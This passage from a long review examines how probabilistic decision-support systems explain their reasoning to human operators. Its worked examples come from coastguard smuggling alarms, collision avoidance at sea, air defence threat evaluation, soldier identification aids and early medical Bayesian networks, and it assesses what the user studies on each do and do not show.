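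It can also mislead operators about which source to trust, though. In the table above, the transponder and web page columns are solid green and the patrol boat's column has three colours, so at a glance the patrol boat looks unreliable, although it may be the only source that has seen the ship. Swapping colours within the rows, so that "tanker" and "Panama" become green and "cargo ship" and "Malta" become orange, makes the database column solid green and gives the other three columns two colours each. Both versions use three colours in the table, and the number of colours per column adds up to seven in both. No version can make every column a single colour, because the database and the patrol boat agree on the type and disagree on the flag. The poster gives no rule for choosing between such versions, so a designer has to pick one, and operators need to learn that a solid column is not evidence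 that a source is reliable.

The second requirement also works badly for measurements. Three radar stations that report speeds of 12.0, 12.1 and 12.3 knots don't really disagree, but their values would get different colours. The same goes for the names "Halcyon" and "Halcyon I". A designer could round the numbers and match similar names before colouring, but this might hide a small difference that matters. Ships sometimes conceal their identity by using a name one letter away from another, and "Phuke" and "Phuket" in the Monique's history would be easy to merge by mistake.

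### From a colour to a probability

Colours show only that sources disagree. To see which sources are probably right, according to the engine, the operator points at a cell. All the values in that observation then appear to the right of the matrix, and all the values reported for that attribute appear below it. Small indicators made of boxes, like those in the explanation graph, show how probable each value is.

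The Halcyon's type shows why this second step is necessary. Suppose the patrol boat gets a ship's type right 95 times in 100, the database 80 times, and the transponder and web page 60 times each. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the ship must be either a tanker or a cargo ship, that both are equally likely at the start, and that the sources make their mistakes independently. The odds that it is a tanker are then

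(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.80 / 0.20) ÷ (0.60 / 0.40)² = 19 × 4 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 34

which is a probability of 0.97. The colours are evenly split, while the engine is nearly certain. Now suppose the officer knows about the fog and thinks the patrol crew was no more reliable than the transponder. Replacing 19 with 1.5 lowers the odds to about 2.7 and the probability to 0.73. That may be low enough to make a second look worthwhile before anyone sends a boat after a tanker.

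Scheepens and colleagues bundle the grey lines that link attributes to hypotheses and route them between the boxes, so that the operator can trace "restricted area violation" back to type, weight and position. The operator can then ignore irrelevant conflicts. If the rule about restricted areas applies to tankers under any flag, the three-way dispute over the Halcyon's flag has no bearing on that alarm, however colourful its row is. However, the lines lead only to attributes, not to particular reports, so the operator can see that type matters to the hypothesis but still has to work out that the conclusion depends on the patrol boat's report.

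### What the experts made of it

The poster ended with a plan to test the display on operational experts. In the 2015 journal version, two groups of domain and operational experts assessed the system through maritime use cases based on real data. According to the abstract, such experts can quickly find and understand complicated patterns in the matrix and relate them to real situations (Scheepens and colleagues). The abstract does not give the number of experts, their questions, their criticisms or how long they took.

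That is reasonable evidence that people who know ships can read the display. This was worth checking because pictures meant to help people understand probability often confuse them. Real data also make a harder test than a designer's own example, because they contain gaps, misspellings and conflicts that nobody planned.

The experts' opinions are much weaker evidence that the display improves decisions. The experts worked through use cases with no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether they would have found the same conflicts in an ordinary table of text. Their opinions also don't measure what they would do with a wrong alarm.

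Testing that would require past alarms with known outcomes, say 20 real and 20 false, and two groups of officers, only one of which sees the reasons. The officers who see only a probability might dismiss 2 of the real alarms and act on 10 of the false ones. The others, who find the display clear and convincing, might dismiss 1 real alarm and act on 16 false ones. If a miss is counted as four times as bad as a false alarm, the display would have raised the total loss from 18 to 20, even though the officers who used it might still recommend it.

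### Errors in the engine's own model

Scheepens and colleagues do not list the model errors they found with their display, but a diagram could expose one.

If an engineer accidentally swaps two numbers in the smuggling model, it may treat honest vessels as more likely than smugglers to meet another vessel at sea. This mistake is easy to miss in a file full of probabilities. In the explanation graph, the arrow from "met another vessel at sea" to "smuggling" turns blue, meaning that a secret meeting makes a vessel *less* suspicious, and anyone from the coastguard would object at once.

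They would have to be looking at the right vessel, though. With the numbers swapped, the meeting has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 instead of 50. A vessel with a signal gap and a meeting gets a probability of 0.0004, far below the alarm threshold, so no alarm sounds and no officer opens the graph. Operators who see the engine's reasons only when an alarm sounds can catch errors that cause false alarms but not errors that prevent real ones. Developers can catch both if they also open the graph for vessels that raised no alarm, and a coastguard could do the same by having officers review a few of these vessels each week.

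The matrix can also expose faults in the incoming data. If one database disagrees with every other source about the flags of many ships, the most likely cause is a fault in how the system reads that database, such as a shifted column. An officer might notice this after seeing the same odd cell for a few days.

### What has been built since

Maritime investigators still want much the same things. *MLOps with Microservices* (2025) describes OCEAN GUARD, a tool for finding anomalies in several types of maritime data. Its developers interviewed the project's stakeholders and determined that an investigator must be able to retrieve positions from different sources, check an object's recorded details, and see why the tool flagged something as anomalous. *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula and colleagues, 2024) describes joint work by MIT Lincoln Laboratory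 and the Coast Guard on explanations for a command centre.

Several recent studies deal with collision avoidance, where the system recommends a manoeuvre instead of raising a suspicion. El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues wrote the international collision rules as logical statements in *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*. Their program turns transponder messages into facts such as "vessel A is ahead of vessel B" and applies the rules to them. The navigator can read a one-line summary, a longer explanation or the full list of facts. Because the program reaches its recommendation through these facts, the explanation can follow its reasoning much more closely than an explanation graph follows a probability calculation.

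The program correctly identified all 101 encounters in a standard test set. This result may overstate its accuracy, because El-Mihoub and colleagues adjusted the angle that counts as "ahead", and the tolerances around it, on those same encounters. The input was also complete and consistent, which real transponder data often are not. The program involves no conflicting reports, such as a patrol boat and a database disagreeing about a ship's type.

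Even a simple explanation can misstate the reasoning behind a recommendation. Under the collision rules, when two powered vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must give way. One sample explanation places the other ship on the port side but concludes that the vessel must give way. The list of facts for the same case gives the ships' positions correctly, so the recommendation appears to be right and the explanation wrong. A navigator who read that explanation could reasonably reject good advice.

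El-Mihoub and colleagues also asked 17 students, all new to navigation tools, about their trust in the recommendations. Without an explanation, 59 per cent reported less trust. Most kinds of explanation raised trust or left it unchanged, but counterfactual explanations, which show how a slightly different situation would lead to different advice, sometimes lowered it. El-Mihoub and colleagues suspect the students mistook the different advice for inconsistency. An experienced navigator probably wouldn't, because small changes in position do change who must give way, so the result may mostly reflect the students' inexperience. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) has a similar limitation, because three of its five participants had never driven a boat. In a simulation, the five supervised autonomous ferries as captains at a shore station, with an AI explanation of a hazard on the screen.

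Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) recruited four experienced deck officers for *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*. The paper's system gives every possible manoeuvre a penalty on each of several objectives, such as collision risk, compliance with the rules and deviation from the planned course. It adds these up and proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The explanation compares the proposal with an alternative, such as slowing down, and names the objective on which the proposal has the biggest advantage.

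This keeps the explanation short but one-sided. Suppose a turn to starboard has a penalty of 4 for collision risk and 9 for leaving the planned course, or 13 in total. Slowing down has a penalty of 10 for collision risk and 4 for the change of speed, or 14 in total. The explanation would include only the fact that the turn keeps the ships farther apart. It would omit the large detour and the near tie between the two options, and an officer who knew about either might choose differently.

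The officers each watched four simulated encounters and accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four officers declined the proposal in an encounter with two oncoming vessels, because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that breaks one of the collision rules. They understood the explanation but had an option that the system lacked, which is a good reason to overrule it. The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system but were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their answers suggested a higher workload. One had ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the plotted route was enough. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request, and warn that some of the enthusiasm may come from novelty. Every officer saw the explanations in every trial, so the study can't show whether the explanations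 changed any decision.

The largest of these studies, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. It drew on 66 completed surveys, about half of them from captains and officers of the watch. Respondents judged pictures of two encounters, first alone and then with the output of a "maritime assistant", which gave a decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. They trusted the assistant about as much after the simple encounter as after the ambiguous one, and most said they had not changed what they intended to do. They had little reason to, because most had already judged the situation correctly and the researchers had made sure the assistant was always right. The survey therefore couldn't detect overreliance, which was one of the respondents' main worries. Several feared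 that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves. Others worried about failed sensors and falsified satellite positions, and the assistant's scores for speed and rudder would look normal even if the position they were based on was false.

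## Air defence: showing the evidence behind a threat or a classification

An air defence operator may have a few minutes to decide whether an aircraft is hostile, and cannot undo a missile strike. A coastguard officer who doubts a smuggling alarm can often investigate for an hour, and can call the patrol boat back if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The reasons shown to an air defence operator therefore have to be useful enough to justify the time spent reading them.

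### Intent, capability and opportunity

Threat evaluation means estimating the intent, capability and opportunity of a detected object to harm something the operator is protecting, according to Riveiro, Lebram and Warston (2014), in *On visualizing threat evaluation configuration processes*. For an aircraft, intent is whether the crew wants to attack, capability is whether it carries weapons that could do damage, and opportunity is whether it is in a position to use them. If a threat requires all three, a probabilistic engine can multiply them:

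P(threat) = P(intent) × P(capability | intent) × P(opportunity | intent and capability)

Suppose one aircraft has values of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.80, and another has 0.90, 0.90 and 0.27. Each set multiplies to about 0.22. The first aircraft is close and probably armed, but its purpose is unclear, so a radio call might clarify it. The second almost certainly means harm but isn't in position yet, so the operator should keep watching it and get ready. As with the two smuggling alarms at 0.50, the operator can't tell from the number alone which response is appropriate.

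The operator has little time to find out. An aircraft 40 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres per second (about the speed of an airliner), arrives in 160 seconds. If the operator has to decide before it comes within 15 kilometres, that leaves 100 seconds, and the aircraft gets 2.5 kilometres closer for every 10 seconds the operator spends reading.

The stakes are also much higher than at sea, so evidence that prevents a mistake is worth far more. The alarm threshold may not change, though, because F / (F + M) depends only on the ratio between the harm from a false alarm (F) and the harm from a miss (M). If the aircraft might be an airliner with 200 people aboard, and the ship it might attack has a crew of 200, the threshold is 0.5, just as it would be if each mistake cost one dollar.

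In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter and reported that it was descending, but the ship's own recorded data showed that it was climbing.

*Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews in which threat evaluators were asked about two possible additions to their displays: the uncertainty in the data and the system's rationale. The two are easy to confuse. "Speed 240 metres per second, give or take 30" expresses uncertainty, while "outside the airway, heading for the ship, no answer on the radio" is a rationale. An operator needs both, because a radar may measure an aircraft's speed almost perfectly and still provide hardly any evidence of what the pilot intends.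 Like the maritime experts' opinions of their display, the interviews can't establish whether either addition improves decisions.

One way around the shortage of time is to explain the system before any aircraft appears. Riveiro, Lebram and Warston built a prototype for the preparation phase that lets users examine how the system's threat estimates depend on its parameters. An operator might learn beforehand, for example, that the system gives a lot of weight to heading and very little to altitude, and wouldn't have to work this out with 100 seconds left. However, designers of military expert systems evaluated the prototype, and it is unclear whether operators would remember such lessons during an attack.

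### What fighter pilots did with more evidence

Fighter pilots have even less attention to spare than operators on the ground. Helldin and Erlandsson write that pilots have to keep flight safety, their own survival in combat and the mission in mind at once.

In one experiment, fighter pilots classified detected objects using three versions of a display. The first showed only text about the object. The second added the system's suggested classification. The third also graphed the sensor values behind the suggestion, including earlier values and their uncertainty.

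The pilots made the most correct classifications with the third version and trusted the system most when using it. They took longer to decide with the second and third versions than with text alone, and reported a slightly higher workload with the third. Their confidence in their decisions was about the same with all three versions. In a questionnaire, they generally expected such an aid to help them make better, faster and more confident decisions once they had trained with it for longer.

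The graph may have added little to the delay, because the pilots were already slower with the second version, which had a suggestion but no graph. A suggestion gives the pilot one more opinion to check against the text, and that takes time whether or not the system shows its reasons.

The gain in accuracy is similarly hard to interpret, because no pilot saw the graph without the suggestion. The graph may have helped because it let pilots check the system's reasoning, or simply because a graph of speed and altitude over time shows what an aircraft is doing more clearly than a block of text. A fourth version with the graph alone would have separated the two explanations.

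The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. Encouragingly, pilots trusted the system most when they were most often right, but an average rating doesn't show whether their trust was justified or they had simply come to like the system. Their confidence didn't change, so if the improvement in accuracy was real, they apparently didn't notice it. In that case, asking them how sure they felt would have been a poor way to choose between the displays.

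The number of pilots matters for all of these results, because small groups produce striking results by chance fairly often and researchers can seldom recruit many fighter pilots. With ten pilots, eight or more would do better with a new display in about one experiment in eighteen even if the display made no difference. A small experiment is even weaker evidence that something had no effect, so the confidence result should be treated as unresolved.

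How much a delay matters depends on the number of aircraft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot classifies 70 per cent of objects correctly in 20 seconds each with text alone, and 80 per cent in 30 seconds each with the graph. If the pilot has 100 seconds and one object to classify, the graph is better. If there are five objects, text is better, because the pilot has time to classify all five and will get 3.5 right on average. With the graph, the pilot has time for only three, will get 2.4 right on average, and leaves two unclassified. A designer could deal with this by showing the suggestion at once and the graph on request, though the pilot would then have to know which objects deserve a closer look.

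Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, tested prototypes in several domains and similarly concluded that transparency can improve operators' performance and help them trust a system to the right degree, but may also increase their workload and slow their decisions. Swedish research on explaining automation in fighter aircraft has continued since. A project summary published by Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, describes great potential for improving pilots' decisions, but the project's own members wrote it.

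### Uncertainty and the worst case

Riveiro led a related experiment on uncertainty alone, *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014). Twenty-two experienced air traffic operators identified objects in an air defence scenario and gave each one a priority. They worked in two groups, and only one group saw the uncertainty in the sensor data. The display showed the accuracy of each sensor value by the thickness of a line, the area where the object might be as a semi-transparent circle, and the quality of the object's track as a number between 0 and 1.

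The group that saw the uncertainty needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification. It also assigned higher priorities and labelled more objects "hostile" or "suspect". The paper suggests that experts assume the worst when the data are uncertain and safety is at stake.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the label leads to. Inaccurate evidence should count for less, so its likelihood ratio should move towards 1 and the probability should move back towards the prior. Most aircraft are harmless, so if the only evidence against one is a blurred radar track, learning how blurred it is should usually make an operator less suspicious. But labelling an aircraft "suspect" may only mean that someone watches it more closely, which takes little effort and is easy to reverse. It can therefore be sensible to move an aircraft from "unknown" to "suspect" because the data are poor,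 though it is much harder to defend moving it to "hostile" for the same reason.

The uncertainty display had no significant effect on how many threats the operators caught or missed, on their false alarms, or on their confidence. This is only weak evidence that the display was harmless, because the experiment was small. If the two groups had 11 operators each, a difference had to be at least about 1.25 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. If operators' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a 5-point change in either direction would very probably have gone undetected.

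Unlike the fighter pilots, these operators did not take longer or report a higher workload. This is plausibly because line thickness adds information to a graph people are already reading, whereas a suggestion or a new panel gives them something else to read.

Expecting danger can have a similar effect to seeing uncertainty. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the final report of a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they reported more people as hostile but did not become significantly better at recognising those who really were hostile. They also made slightly more false alarms. An alarm is also a warning, so it may incline the operator to see a threat before looking at the evidence.

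### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

The same project studied a simpler kind of explanation, telling people how often a system is right. The system was an identification aid for soldiers on foot. A device on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. Only a working transponder can answer, so the lack of an answer may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

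Suppose a soldier meets 100 enemies, 100 friends and no civilians, and friendly transponders work 90 per cent of the time. All 100 enemies and 10 of the friends are silent, so the probability that a silent person is an enemy is 100 / 110, or 0.91. If the transponders work only half the time, 50 friends are silent and the probability drops to 0.67. If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy go, the threshold for firing is 0.9. On the evidence of the aid alone, the soldier should then fire in the first case and hold fire in the second, although the aid gives the same output in both.

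Soldiers can also see the person they are aiming at, and this makes it difficult to measure how much they rely on the aid. The Canadian researchers used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from their general readiness to fire (response bias). The best response bias can be calculated. A soldier who gets no answer should fire only if the likelihood ratio of what he sees, enemy against friend, is greater than

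β = [P(friend | no answer) / P(enemy | no answer)] × (F / M)

If transponders work 90 per cent of the time, β is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so a person who looks equally like an enemy and a friend is just over the threshold for firing. If they work half the time, β is 4.5, and the soldier also needs clear visual evidence that the person is an enemy. A soldier who still fires at 0.9 when transponders work half the time is relying on the aid too much, while one who waits for 4.5 when they work 90 per cent of the time is relying on it too little.

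Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used this measure to test whether it helps to tell people the aid's true reliability. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves, but those who were told it trusted the aid and relied on it appropriately. This is one of the clearest successes among these studies, and it involved giving participants only a single number, without explaining the aid's reasoning.

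Bryant also reports that people trusted the aid more if they believed it was reliable, and relied on it more if they trusted it, but that belief and reliance were only loosely related. He concludes that belief affects reliance through trust. That fits the figures, because if trust were the only connection, the correlation between belief and reliance would be the product of the other two correlations. If each of those were 0.5, it would be just 0.25. His conclusion also means that an accurate figure on the screen may not change what a soldier does if he already dislikes the aid.

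In a further experiment, participants were better at telling enemies from friends when the aid showed its reliability with a graphic that faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability and identification appeared in one display rather than separately.

These were all computer simulations, and nobody was in danger. Bryant had hoped to use a real field exercise to evaluate the project's models of how soldiers make such decisions, but gave up because organisers were very reluctant to change their exercises for an experiment. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that people can use a reliability figure, but they tell us much less about whether people would do so under fire.

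### The US Army's three levels

The most widely used account of what a military system should show its operator comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide the information into three levels. They had robots and other autonomous "agents" in mind, but the levels are easy to apply to an air defence system:

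| Level | What the operator learns | An air defence example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Basic information | The system's current state, goals and proposed action | "Track 7 is hostile; warn it by radio" |
| 2. Rationale | The reasoning and constraints behind the proposal | "It left the airway and turned towards the ship" |
| 3. Outcomes | Predicted consequences, chance of success and uncertainty | "Within missile range in 90 seconds; 30 per cent chance that it is civilian" |

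Seeing how an unreliable system works should make operators trust it less, so Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise as operators see more. They judge transparency by whether operators accept correct advice and override wrong advice, and point out that an override does not help if the operator then makes a different mistake. They expect workload to rise because there is more to read, unless the display is well integrated or the system takes over some of the operator's calculations.

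They also accept that an operator may not need every level, and that the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough when time is short. Time is nearly always short in air defence, so this is a reasonable argument against showing the rationale there, but only if the predicted outcome is sound. If a ship's system had classified the airliner as an attacking fighter, the proposed action and predicted outcome would both look consistent, and the crew would need the evidence itself, such as the altitude over the past minute, to see that something was wrong.

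Researchers have since tested the model many times. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) found 17 suitable experiments on transparency, eight of which used the Army's levels. About half were military. In one, the display for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers showed the robot's remaining resources and priorities, the expected effect on its resources later, and how uncertain all of this was.

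Transparency tended to improve performance and people's awareness of the situation without adding to their workload, at least when they were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it. The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well the new information fitted into the main display. Two earlier reviews, each covering five experiments, had found inconsistent results. Different teams put different information into the same level, so two experiments on "level 2" may not have tested the same thing. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually makes people better at deciding when to accept advice, but that some experiments found no benefit, and that in one the extra information biased people towards agreeing with the system.

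In several recent experiments, participants managed uninhabited vehicles with the help of automated advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people who saw more of the reasoning used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. They received advice in every condition, so the explanation may have helped them check it faster. The fighter pilots were slower, but the comparison was with a display that gave them no advice to check.

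The same experiment also tested whether showing the system's confidence in each piece of advice helps (alarms that display their own likelihood work on this principle). Participants relied less on advice marked low-confidence. They rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, decided more slowly, and were no more accurate overall. A low confidence figure gives operators a reason to be careful but no hint about what to check. If half of such advice is right, rejecting more of it at random loses as many good decisions as it gains, on average. The soldiers' reliability figure was more useful, perhaps because they could combine it with something they saw for themselves.

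In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the amount of additional information and the presence of a recommendation separately, which the fighter pilots' experiment did not do. They expected the information to matter most to people who had no recommendation and had to work everything out alone. Those people did seem to examine it more closely, but the information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. This suggests that the graph may have helped the pilots by letting them check the suggestion, but managing vehicles differs enough from classifying aircraft that the result doesn't settle the question.

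*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that giving people feedback on their own trust, to align it with the system's abilities, did not make them more accurate in using its advice, with or without extra transparency.

### A threat model for undersea cables

An operator has far more time to assess a ship lingering above an undersea communications cable than an approaching aircraft, so the system can give a longer explanation. Kowalski, Zocholl and Jousselme (2020), in *Explainability in threat assessment with evidential networks and sensitivity spaces*, applied the model of opportunity, capability and intent to vessels that might damage or tamper with such cables. Their system combines information from several sources and takes into account that some are only partly reliable. It uses evidence theory instead of ordinary probability.

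In ordinary probability, an engine that assigns 0.4 to "threat" must assign 0.6 to "harmless", even with no evidence that the vessel is harmless. Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, allows it to assign 0.4 to "threat", nothing to "harmless" and leave 0.6 uncommitted, meaning that the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two. This separates ignorance from balanced evidence. A vessel nobody has looked at and a vessel with equally strong reports on both sides might each get a probability of 0.5, but in evidence theory the first would be entirely uncommitted. The theory also allows for a doubtful source by simply moving part of its weight to "uncommitted".

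Suppose a patrol crew's report supports "threat" with a weight of 0.8, but the source is only half reliable. Its weight falls to 0.4 and the other 0.6 is uncommitted. The ship's voyage plan supports "harmless" with 0.5 and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The standard method, Dempster's rule, multiplies each part of one report by each part of the other:

| | Plan: harmless (0.5) | Plan: uncommitted (0.5) |
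| --- | --- | --- |
| Patrol: threat (0.4) | Contradiction, 0.20 | Threat, 0.20 |
| Patrol: uncommitted (0.6) | Harmless, 0.30 | Uncommitted, 0.30 |

The rule then discards the contradiction and divides the remaining values by 0.80. This gives 0.25 to "threat" and 0.375 to "harmless", and leaves 0.375 uncommitted. The support for a threat therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.625, depending on how much of the uncommitted part further evidence would assign to "threat".

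Throwing away the contradiction can produce a badly wrong result. Suppose one source gives 0.99 to "fishing boat" and 0.01 to "cable-repair ship", while another gives 0.99 to "warship" and 0.01 to "cable-repair ship". The repair ship is the only possibility both sources allow, so the rule makes it certain, even though each source gave it only 0.01. If the engine instead treats each source as 90 per cent reliable, the repair ship gets only about 0.01. A system like this therefore depends heavily on its estimates of how reliable the sources are.

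Kowalski and colleagues used their model to assess four vessels of different types, and demonstrated the explanations in more detail on one of them. The explanations rely on what they call sensitivity spaces, in which they compare how different pieces of information affect the reasoning. They also show how source quality changes the assessment, which the coastguard's evidence matrix doesn't show directly because it colours good and bad sources alike.

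If the operator decides that the patrol crew is completely reliable after all, "threat" rises from 0.25 to 0.67 and the uncommitted weight falls from 0.375 to 0.17. If the operator ignores the crew's report, "threat" falls to zero and the uncommitted weight rises to 0.5. Displaying these changes would show the operator that the assessment depends mainly on whether to believe one patrol crew, and that a second look at the ship would be more useful than another search of the databases. Four vessels are enough to demonstrate the method, but an experiment with operators would be needed to find out whether they can read such an explanation.

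The uncommitted part can also affect whether the system should raise an alarm. If a vessel's support lies between 0.25 and 0.625, an alarm threshold of 0.2 means the system should raise an alarm however the uncommitted part is assigned. A threshold of 0.5 falls inside the range, so the theory alone doesn't determine whether to raise one. The designer then has to add a rule, such as using the middle of the range, and the operator needs to know that rule.

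## An early controlled test of explanations for a medical Bayesian network

By the early 1990s, medical researchers had run an experiment in which doctors in training used a Bayesian network both with and without explanations. At the time, many people in artificial intelligence doubted that anyone could explain a probabilistic engine.

### The problem in the late 1980s

Elsaesser (2013), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, reproduces one of the rules that the medical program MYCIN printed to explain its conclusions. If an unidentified organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A doctor can read that and agree or object. (Elsaesser wrote in the late 1980s, and 2013 is the date of the online edition.)

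Elsaesser also quotes an claim, too pessimistic even at the time, from a well-known AI handbook of the early 1980s that there was no easy way to make the workings of a program based on Bayes' rule understandable to outsiders. GLADYS, a system for diagnosing dyspepsia, displayed a table of the factors for and against its conclusion, and Norton (1986), in *An Explanation Mechanism for Bayesian Inferencing Systems*, proposed a measure of how much one event affects a variable of interest.

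The 0.8 in the printed rule is the strength of the rule, not the probability of the conclusion. Most rule-based systems also did not explain how applying a rule changed the system's certainty. Elsaesser argues that such printouts encourage base-rate neglect. A doctor could easily read the 0.8 as the probability that the organism belongs to the family, regardless of how rare that family is.

His own program put Bayes' rule into sentences. It had eleven phrases for probabilities, from "highly improbable" to "almost certain", and ten for changes, such as "somewhat more likely". For a chemical that might cause cancer, it printed how likely this was from the chemical's structure alone, how expected the test result was, and how likely cancer was now. The wording depended on how surprising the evidence was, for a reason that is clear if Bayes' rule is rearranged:

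P(H | E) / P(H) = P(E | H) / P(E)

Evidence makes a hypothesis much more probable if that evidence is rare overall but common when the hypothesis is true. For example, signal gaps are rare overall but common in smuggling cases.

The phrases would work poorly for a coastguard, though, because most suspicious vessels would get the same ones. The rise from 0.001 to 0.020 after a signal gap would be described as "a great deal more likely" but still "highly improbable". Elsaesser acknowledges that the scale needs adjusting where probabilities cluster at one end.

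He tested the sentences on two groups of about 50 technical staff at MITRE, the American research organisation where he worked. Both groups answered seven textbook problems by choosing one of five ranges for a probability, but only one group saw explanations. Most people in the group without them neglected the prior, while the other group's answers were noticeably closer to the correct range. However, the program's explanations end by stating the posterior in words, so participants could have found the right range by reading the last sentence. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people will accept a surprising answer than that they understood it.

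### Following influences and comparing stories

In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, written in 1990 but put online much later, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) started from how people reason without a formula. They recorded people thinking aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and may have a cold or a cat allergy. The participants used two strategies, and Henrion and Druzdzel turned each into a way of explaining a Bayesian network.

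A version with three variables (cold, cat and sneezing) is enough to show both. They set the prior probability at 0.08 for a cold and 0.10 for a cat. A cold alone makes Harry sneeze with probability 0.90, and a cat alone with probability 0.72. He doesn't sneeze for any other reason.

The strategy they call qualitative belief propagation follows the direction of each influence through the network. Both causes make sneezing more probable, so sneezing makes both causes more probable. If Harry then sees a cat, the cat accounts for the sneezing and a cold becomes less probable, which is the explaining away described earlier. Henrion and Druzdzel worked out exactly when this happens. For two causes A and B that are independent beforehand, and an effect C that has occurred, learning that A is present lowers the probability of B if

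P(C | both) × P(C | neither) < P(C | A only) × P(C | B only)

Here the left side is 0.97 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.90 × 0.72 = 0.65, so the influence is negative. The influence is positive for some other effects. For example, smoke may require both flammable material and a source of ignition, so finding one after seeing smoke makes the other more probable.

The sign of a longer path is the product of the signs of its links. Suppose Harry hasn't seen a cat but has noticed paw prints, and then hears a dog bark. The dog accounts for the paw prints, so a cat is less probable. An allergy is then less probable too, so a cold is more probable. The two negative influences combine into a positive one. Most people can follow this reasoning without numbers, even though it isn't obvious that a barking dog is evidence of a cold.

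The signs don't show how much a probability changes. With the paper's numbers, the barking raises the probability of a cold from 0.27 to 0.45, but the explanation would read the same if the probability had risen only to 0.28. An operator needs to know whether the probability of smuggling is above the alarm threshold, and the direction of each influence isn't enough to determine that. The method is also problematic when evidence reaches a hypothesis by two paths with opposite signs. Henrion and Druzdzel restricted it to networks with at most one path between any two variables.

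The other strategy compares complete stories, or scenarios, and was the more common one in the recordings. Three stories could account for the sneezing:

| Story | Probability, given the sneezing |
| --- | --- |
| A cat and no cold | 0.48 |
| A cold and no cat | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.06 |

Two of the stories include a cold, and their combined probability is about 0.52. If Harry sees a cat, the story without a cat is ruled out and the probability of a cold falls to about 0.1. Henrion and Druzdzel's program printed the most probable stories for and against a hypothesis, listed the main differences between them, and grouped the remaining stories together.

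This would work well for the smuggling alarm at 0.50. From the counts given earlier, the leading story, at 48 per cent, is a smuggler in good coverage who went silent and met another vessel. The next, at 34 per cent, is an honest vessel that sailed through a coverage hole and happened to meet another. An officer reading the second story would know to check the coverage map. The coastguard's explanation graph would suggest that check only if the designer had added a suitably worded box.

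Each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of stories. Henrion and Druzdzel expect two to four stories to account for most of the probability in many real cases, which is plausible for a small network but less so for one with dozens of unobserved variables. They add that an improbable story may be worth showing if it ends in a death.

*Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013) summarises a preliminary experiment by Druzdzel and Henrion. People who practised with scenario explanations came to understand the system's reasoning better than people who practised without explanations, but not significantly better than people who received explanations based on propagation.

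### Removing findings to see which ones mattered

Suermondt and Cooper developed INSITE, a program for users who are surprised by a Bayesian network's conclusion. It identifies the findings (observed values) that most affected the conclusion, then the paths through the network by which they affected it.

INSITE measures how much a finding matters by removing it and recomputing the probability. The same approach was one possible way to weight the explanation graph's arrows. In the smuggling example, the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.048 without the signal gap and to 0.020 without the meeting at sea. INSITE measures each change by cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but the method works with other measures, and the simple drop in probability is enough here.

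Removing a piece of evidence can also show that it counts against a conclusion. When the evidence includes the vessel being in a coverage hole, the probability of smuggling is 0.048. Removing that fact raises the probability to 0.50. Removing all the evidence would lower it from 0.048 to 0.001. Because these changes go in opposite directions, INSITE would mark the coverage hole as conflicting with the rest of the evidence.

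Removing findings one at a time can hide redundant ones, as it could in the explanation graph. Suppose a radar station and a patrol aircraft both report the same meeting, and each is so reliable that the other adds nothing:

| Findings the engine uses | Probability of smuggling |
| --- | --- |
| Gap, radar report, aircraft report | 0.50 |
| Gap, radar report | 0.50 |
| Gap, aircraft report | 0.50 |
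| Radar report, aircraft report | 0.048 |
| Gap | 0.020 |

Removing either the radar report or the aircraft report changes nothing, so the gap looks like the only reason for the alarm. An officer who can explain the gap some other way might not realise that anyone had seen a meeting.

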